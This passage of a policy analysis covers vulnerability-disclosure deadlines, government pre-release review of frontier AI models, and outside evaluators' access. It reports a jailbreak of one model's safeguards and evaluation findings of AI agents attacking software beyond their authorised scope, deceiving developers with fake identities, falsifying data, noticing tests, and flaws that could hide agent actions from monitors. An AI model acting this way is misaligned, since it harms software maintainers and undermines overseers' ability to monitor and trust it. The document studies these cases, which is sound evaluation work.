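Project Zero and Anthropic argue, like Landolt and colleagues, that keeping a flaw secret now works for less time because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find it. Anthropic says it is already seeing more of these rediscoveries. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That fits the argument, but the figure is a count, not a rate, and a bounty that gets many more reports will also get more duplicates. The duplicates also come from people who report flaws, not from attackers.

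If rediscovery is more common, Arora and his co-authors' model supports a shorter deadline. But in that model, a deadline works partly by putting pressure on the software maker, and pressure doesn't help a volunteer already working at full capacity. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that software makers objected mainly to shortening the deadline immediately. Partly for that reason, Project Zero is shortening it in stages. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys considered their objections fair but thought the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. He also pointed out that an organisation that installs patches once a month will now lag behind disclosure.

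Nobody in this debate seems to want a general deadline longer than 90 days, but there is a case for more time for particular kinds of software. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure, where patches are hard to install, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. A weakness in an encryption method may have no patch.

Project Zero's decision to stop waiting an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing details is harder to defend than a shorter deadline for writing the patch. Some attackers still lack the skill or tools to work backwards from a patch, and a full explanation helps them while users are still updating. Project Zero thinks the delay gives people a false sense of secrecy, and hopes that ending it will make software makers deliver updates faster. Some makers can do that, but a company whose component sits inside another company's device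 has much less control over when users get the fix.

The two developers also disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero argues that a severe flaw should have the same deadline as a minor one because it is no more likely to be discovered. That makes sense for a single flaw, because severity raises the harm from leaving it secret and unfixed as well as the harm from publishing it too early. But maintainers with hundreds of reports have to choose which to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws at least encourages them to start with those.

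### Governments that must hear early

The EU and China have rules that partly determine who is warned of a software flaw and in what order, which finders and software makers would otherwise decide. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports since 11 September 2026, and China's rules took effect on 1 September 2021.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
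| Who must report | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Makers of network products, including software, in China |
| Which flaws | Those that attackers are already exploiting | All flaws in their products |
| Who receives the report | A national response team and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Deadline | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | Two days |
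| Limits on finders | None comparable | Generally no publication before a fix, and no sharing of unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker |

Most flaws that AI models find don't fall under the European reporting duty, because nobody is known to be exploiting them. If Claude finds an unexploited flaw in a router, the router's maker can repair it without telling any European authority, but a Chinese maker would have to tell the ministry within two days. The Chinese government will therefore probably learn of a flaw reported to a Chinese company long before a 30-day or 90-day deadline expires.

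The main objection to both laws is that a government could use an unpatched flaw for spying instead of helping to fix it. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts made this argument in an open letter about the draft European law and warned that a store of reports on unpatched flaws would itself attract hackers. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the response team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also reduces the risk, since at least one attacker already knows about them, but a government could still use the same flaw against other targets before a patch arrives.

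The concern is more serious in China, where the ministry receives reports of flaws that attackers may not have found yet. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and outsiders can't see which reported flaws, if any, the hackers used.

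In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software. The foundation could fix the flaw, so under Manion's rule it was the right place to start. But the Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

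## Should the government see a model before other users?

American developers have let their government test some models before release since 2024. In June 2026, the government also began to influence who could use them. It forced Anthropic to take two models offline, then asked OpenAI to limit a new one to customers that officials had approved. The case for letting the government test models early is much stronger than the case for letting it choose their users.

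### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

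According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The ordinary version might refuse to write an exploit that it is capable of writing, so testing only that version would measure the model's refusals rather than its capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on national security. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

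By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how long before release it receives a model, and it did not claim any power to delay the release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

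### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), went further than these agreements by giving the government a role in deciding who gets a model early. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could show the government any "covered frontier model" before releasing it to others.

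The government's review covers a model if its hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold after consulting other officials. Only hacking abilities count, so the review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking. Developers who don't know the threshold have to ask the government whether their model passes it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

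Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, instead counts the 30 days back from public release.

The difference matters most to defenders such as software makers and power companies, who would have to fix most of the flaws. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full 30 days of early access. Under the order, these companies get the model on 31 March at the earliest, and the public gets it later, on a date the developer chooses. If the 30 days ran until public release instead, the companies could start on 1 March, at the same time as the government.

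The 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The framework also lets the government help developers choose the trusted partners. The order gives no criteria beyond the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. None of Glasswing's launch partners was this kind of organisation.

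Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. But that statement does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. In his letter, which Bloomberg News (2026) saw, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off every customer that evening.

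The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

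Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If so, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report out of foreign hands.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

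A better argument for the order than the flaws Amazon found is that a small gap in Fable's safeguards might lead to a larger one, which would expose the abilities of Mythos. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical questions later. That reasoning could justify suspending Fable for a few days while experts checked the report, but it was offline for 19 days.

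The government also had an earlier chance to raise its concerns. Anthropic says that US officials were among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. However, S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. CAISI is in the same department, so Lutnick could have consulted it without such a review, but no public account indicates whether he did. Early testing is of little use if the officials who decide on restrictions don't use the results.

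### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline for another few days. Releasing only the model with fewer safeguards makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

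Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how the company releases future models. The department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

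Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought that of the old safeguards, the promises probably did more than the filter to end the dispute.

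Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent process. It argued that if every narrow way around a model's safeguards led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale to rate how serious such bypasses are. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion.

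### Was the directive legal?

Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter also relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations. Bloomberg News describes the cited laws as covering civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

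The department imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence. It often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

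Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, argues that there was no export to restrict. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the model. Loveless would reply that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. They have, but someone who receives exported software normally has a copy of it. Phillips-Robins' objection therefore seems strong for customers. It seems weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them may work with the model's code or parameters, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export".

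On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the department about what looked like a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls twelve days later, which removed the immediate reason to settle the legal question.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and what the models could do. On 26 June, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. About 20 customers had approval at first, and OpenAI did not identify them publicly. It released the models to the public on 9 July.

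The strongest of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk scale. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the model found bugs and parts of exploits in Firefox and Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome is built, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. On the ExploitBench test, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as much output.

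OpenAI said that giving the government access first should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. It agreed to do so this time because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks. OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, but the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been risky.

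The table shows which customers could use each model during these weeks.

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | General public | Not released |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| 26–30 June | Roughly 100 approved companies and agencies | Nobody | About 20 approved customers |
| 1–8 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow in coordination with the government | General public | Approved customers |
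| From 9 July | As above | General public | General public |

The government seems to have continued approving customers after the restrictions ended. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that new members of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. The requirement may since have narrowed, at least for Anthropic, to the joint reviews for Specialized Access.

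### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials then showed it to selected technology companies.

More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the framework was still unpublished and that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A month later, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) found no public criteria for trusted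 partners. The White House had not announced that it had published the framework by then, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the test questions were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the government could publish the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to appeal without revealing the test questions or the NSA's concerns.

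As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified but having outside experts at federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standards. The Federation proposes this check because, by its reading, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. These criteria could resemble Manion's rule for software flaws.

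### CAISI loses its director and stops publishing

By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it was in a weak position to carry out these tests. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader. One director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was now also running the centre. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

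The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation changed a release or officials ignored it.

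### Why the government might go first

Government testers know things that a developer doesn't. Intelligence agencies may know which American networks foreign hackers are targeting and what methods they use. In a classified test, officials can test a model on those methods without revealing them to the company. The developer also makes money from releasing its model, so an early check by someone with no financial stake in the release is valuable even if the company is careful.

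Early access could also give public agencies time to protect their own systems. With warning of what a model can do, an agency can disconnect vulnerable machines, look for signs of a break-in and repair software it wrote itself. The same order directed agencies to prioritize defending their networks.

But the government can't repair most of the software it uses. If it finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft has to write the patch. Organisations then need time to test it, so 30 days may be barely enough even when the patch already exists. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check flaws and coordinate patches with industry. If it works well, it could bring in software makers quickly, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal year 2027.

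A voluntary preview also leaves out developers who choose not to take part. Z.ai, for example, is unlikely to give the NSA early access to an open-weight model, so the government can test it only after it is public, when attackers can use it too.

### Objections to a government preview

#### Favouritism

Critics mostly object to officials choosing a model's customers. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an informal licensing regime. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out the company.

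The government also targeted OpenAI two weeks later, but with a request rather than the threats of prosecution Anthropic faced. The difference could reflect favouritism, or it could be because Anthropic's model was already on sale when officials heard of the bypass. Officials haven't published their reasons, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Developers choose early users without much transparency too. Glasswing, for example, has unnamed members. The government's choice has wider effects, though. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI, but both developers may have to refuse a firm that the government rejects.

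#### An advantage for large firms

Large developers have the resources to work closely with officials. In June, Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. A small company can't match that, and if it hasn't seen the framework, it doesn't know what to prepare for. The threshold limits this problem somewhat, since few small companies can train a model that is among the best at hacking. Publishing the procedure would help those that can, and would have little downside for the government.

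#### Offensive use

The agency that sets the threshold also breaks into foreign computers. In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency with early access to a model could use it to find software flaws and keep them for spying. Experts raised the same objection to Europe's and China's reporting rules. Under those rules, a government has to wait for someone to report a flaw, but with a frontier model it can search any software it chooses.

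The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during the preview, but the public doesn't know whether the framework contains any. The order also doesn't require agencies to tell software makers about every flaw they find. There is no public evidence that an agency has used a preview to prepare attacks, though such evidence would almost certainly be classified. The Congressional Research Service warns that foreign hackers could target the sensitive information about models and flaws that federal agencies would collect.

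#### Delay for defenders

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the June ban was hampering defensive work. Anthropic left its other models online, so some Glasswing members could probably fall back on Mythos Preview. Fable's customers had to return to weaker models, while attackers kept the open-weight models they already had.

A routine 30-day preview would also leave defenders less time before attackers catch up. Lee and Barry's estimate implies that software makers would otherwise have six to seven months. They would lose about 15% of that time if open-weight developers keep to their own schedule while the government tests.

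Much of this delay is avoidable. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so the government could agree to start testing on the same day as the companies that maintain the most widely used software. Officials would still see the model before the public does, and if they found a flaw in Windows, Microsoft would already have the model to help repair it.

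## When do outside evaluators see a model, and what can they certify?

Outside evaluators usually get a frontier model shortly before its release. The developer decides which version they test, how long they have it and often what they may publish. The evaluators can report what the model did in their tests, but they have no authority to certify it as safe or to stop its release.

### Five points at which a test can happen

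Testing early gives the developer more time to act on the result, but a late test is more informative about the model people will use, because training and safeguards can change right up to release.

If evaluators find a problem during training, the developer can change the data or the rewards, or abandon the run. Testing at this stage may also catch problems that later tests miss. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators think a check at the end of development can't detect behaviour that appears during training or when the company's own staff use the model.

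The next opportunity is before internal use. A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has it. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face from an internal test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has since required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developer and users intend, before staff can use them. A period of restricted use follows. A bad result keeps the model away from the company's own systems, but OpenAI runs this check itself.

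Before selected partners get access, an evaluator's finding can still shorten the list of partners or lead to stricter safeguards. On 26 June, the day OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first approved customers, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model. METR had tested the finished model and a "railfree" version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Training was over by then, so fixing a problem in the model itself would have delayed the release.

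Shortly before release, a developer can strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch, but outsiders may not have time to check the fix. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that its outside testers had verified. UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

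After release, the developer can still tighten the model's filters, cut off users or withdraw it, unless it is open-weight. Tests of open-weight models, such as those UK AISI ran on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, mostly help other people prepare.

### What UK AISI found, and when OpenAI knew

UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview by 20 April 2026, within two weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, judging by the report's place in AISI's chronological list. AISI found that the model was better than earlier ones at short hacking puzzles and much better at multi-step simulated attacks. Its average pass rate on expert-level tasks was 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 later reached 71.4%.

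The list doesn't say when the institute first had access to Mythos Preview. Some Glasswing partners had been using the model for weeks by the time the results came out. Everyone else got some warning, because Anthropic didn't release a model of the same class to the public until about seven weeks later.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

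GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on open-source software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra also used fake identities to deceive developers and argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. But OpenAI already had the main finding. Its system card, dated 3 September, describes the malicious code and the fake identities in a section on AISI's tests, and the card's list of later changes doesn't include adding that section. The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement had left these findings out.

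The card gives lower figures than AISI's report. By the card's count, Astra went after targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the card and the report probably draw on different sets of runs. OpenAI therefore knew what kind of behaviour AISI had found, but perhaps not how high the final rate would be.

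It is unclear whether the finding changed the release. OpenAI did start monitoring outside customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools, but it attributed this to what it had learned from using Astra internally.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Socket, said that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 29.2% support claims about different sets of exercises. OpenAI has itself recommended that evaluators specify which claim their test can support. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

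The order was the same for the next model. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the most sensitive part of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, whereas Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The test had no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

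OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. AISI told the prime minister before it told the public. When the results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice would have been more useful before the launch, although publishing test results early would reveal a developer's plans.

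### Time, access and permission to publish

Outside evaluators depend on the developer even when it invites them to test a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so neither has much leverage if OpenAI offers too little time.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. UK AISI also had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra while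 it carries out tasks.

Evaluators of the same model can get different access. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but Apollo couldn't, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

The developer may also influence what evaluators publish. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. When METR (2026) reported on the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI requested redactions and gave feedback that led METR to edit the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR disclosed all this, which helps readers judge the reports, but readers can't see what METR removed.

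A pilot from 21 July to 11 August gave evaluators closer access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

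The pilot gave outsiders little they could check. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

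### The embedded evaluations of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced longer arrangements of this kind with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It called their staff "embedded assessors". The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, with ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Duration | What it can publish |
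|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope | Not given | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
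| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model and inspect records of the training run. METR chooses what to look for, but only within that run.

Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that tough testing doesn't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. It can examine relevant code, training data and records of flagged behaviour, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold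 it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's staff choose which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its publications, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood had no comparable freedom.

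Employees' statements are harder to publish, because Apollo can report them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish independently that they are true. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, and Apollo can't verify it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but it can't tell readers that the monitor was off.

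### Is this employee-like access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He was matching Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say the November agreements fall far short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage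 someone from reporting a problem.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible.

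Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also viewed the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman publicly promised far more. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw more of these negotiations than most critics did.

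OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also pointed out that the assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

AI companies have a reasonable case for some limits because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals. Narrow access can also be useful, since two people found serious flaws in three weeks during the summer pilot. The lack of standards may explain why OpenAI started small, but Altman still promised more, and that promise remains unexplained. The critics are right about it, because an employee doesn't normally need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to.

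Anthropic's pledge was as broad as Altman's, which also seemed generous until OpenAI turned it into contracts, so this comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's programme is better. As with OpenAI, whether Anthropic keeps its word would depend on which records the evaluators can read without asking, whom they can talk to, and who has the final say on what they publish.

### Tests, audits and certificates

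In a test, evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. An audit checks whether a company has done what a rule, a contract or its own policy requires. A certificate is a formal statement by a recognised body that a model or company meets a standard, so that others can rely on it.

UK AISI's evaluations are tests, which can show that Astra can break into a particular network but not whether OpenAI ever skipped its check before internal use. To find that out, an auditor would need to compare the company's rules with its records, and probably interview the people who did the work. Apollo's review of whether models attempted subversion during internal use is closer to an audit than a three-day test is, but it still examines the models' behaviour more than the company's. The planned second stage of Transluce's work is the closest to an audit because it includes information on how OpenAI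 uses test results to decide on releases.

None of these evaluators issues a certificate, and one would be hard to write because a test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack under the conditions tested, but not that it is unable to. AISI noted that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could each have improved the model's results in its December test. Test results can therefore justify holding a model back more easily than they can justify releasing it.

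Careful evaluators make modest claims. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that its test of GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This finding is relative, and no one had certified those other models as safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes the purpose of outside assessments modestly, as confirming safety claims or adding evidence for them.

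The developer then decides what to conclude from the evidence. Before Astra's release, the security lab Irregular found that the model could solve 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra "Critical", largely because its own experts had watched the model break into a browser and an operating system. That rating was more cautious than Irregular's results alone would have required. But a company could also give more weight to the reassuring test, and the outside evaluators could not overrule it.

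A certificate would also have to specify which version it covers. If a developer changes the safeguards after the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, someone has to test them again for the certificate to cover the version in use.

### Must a release wait for the result?

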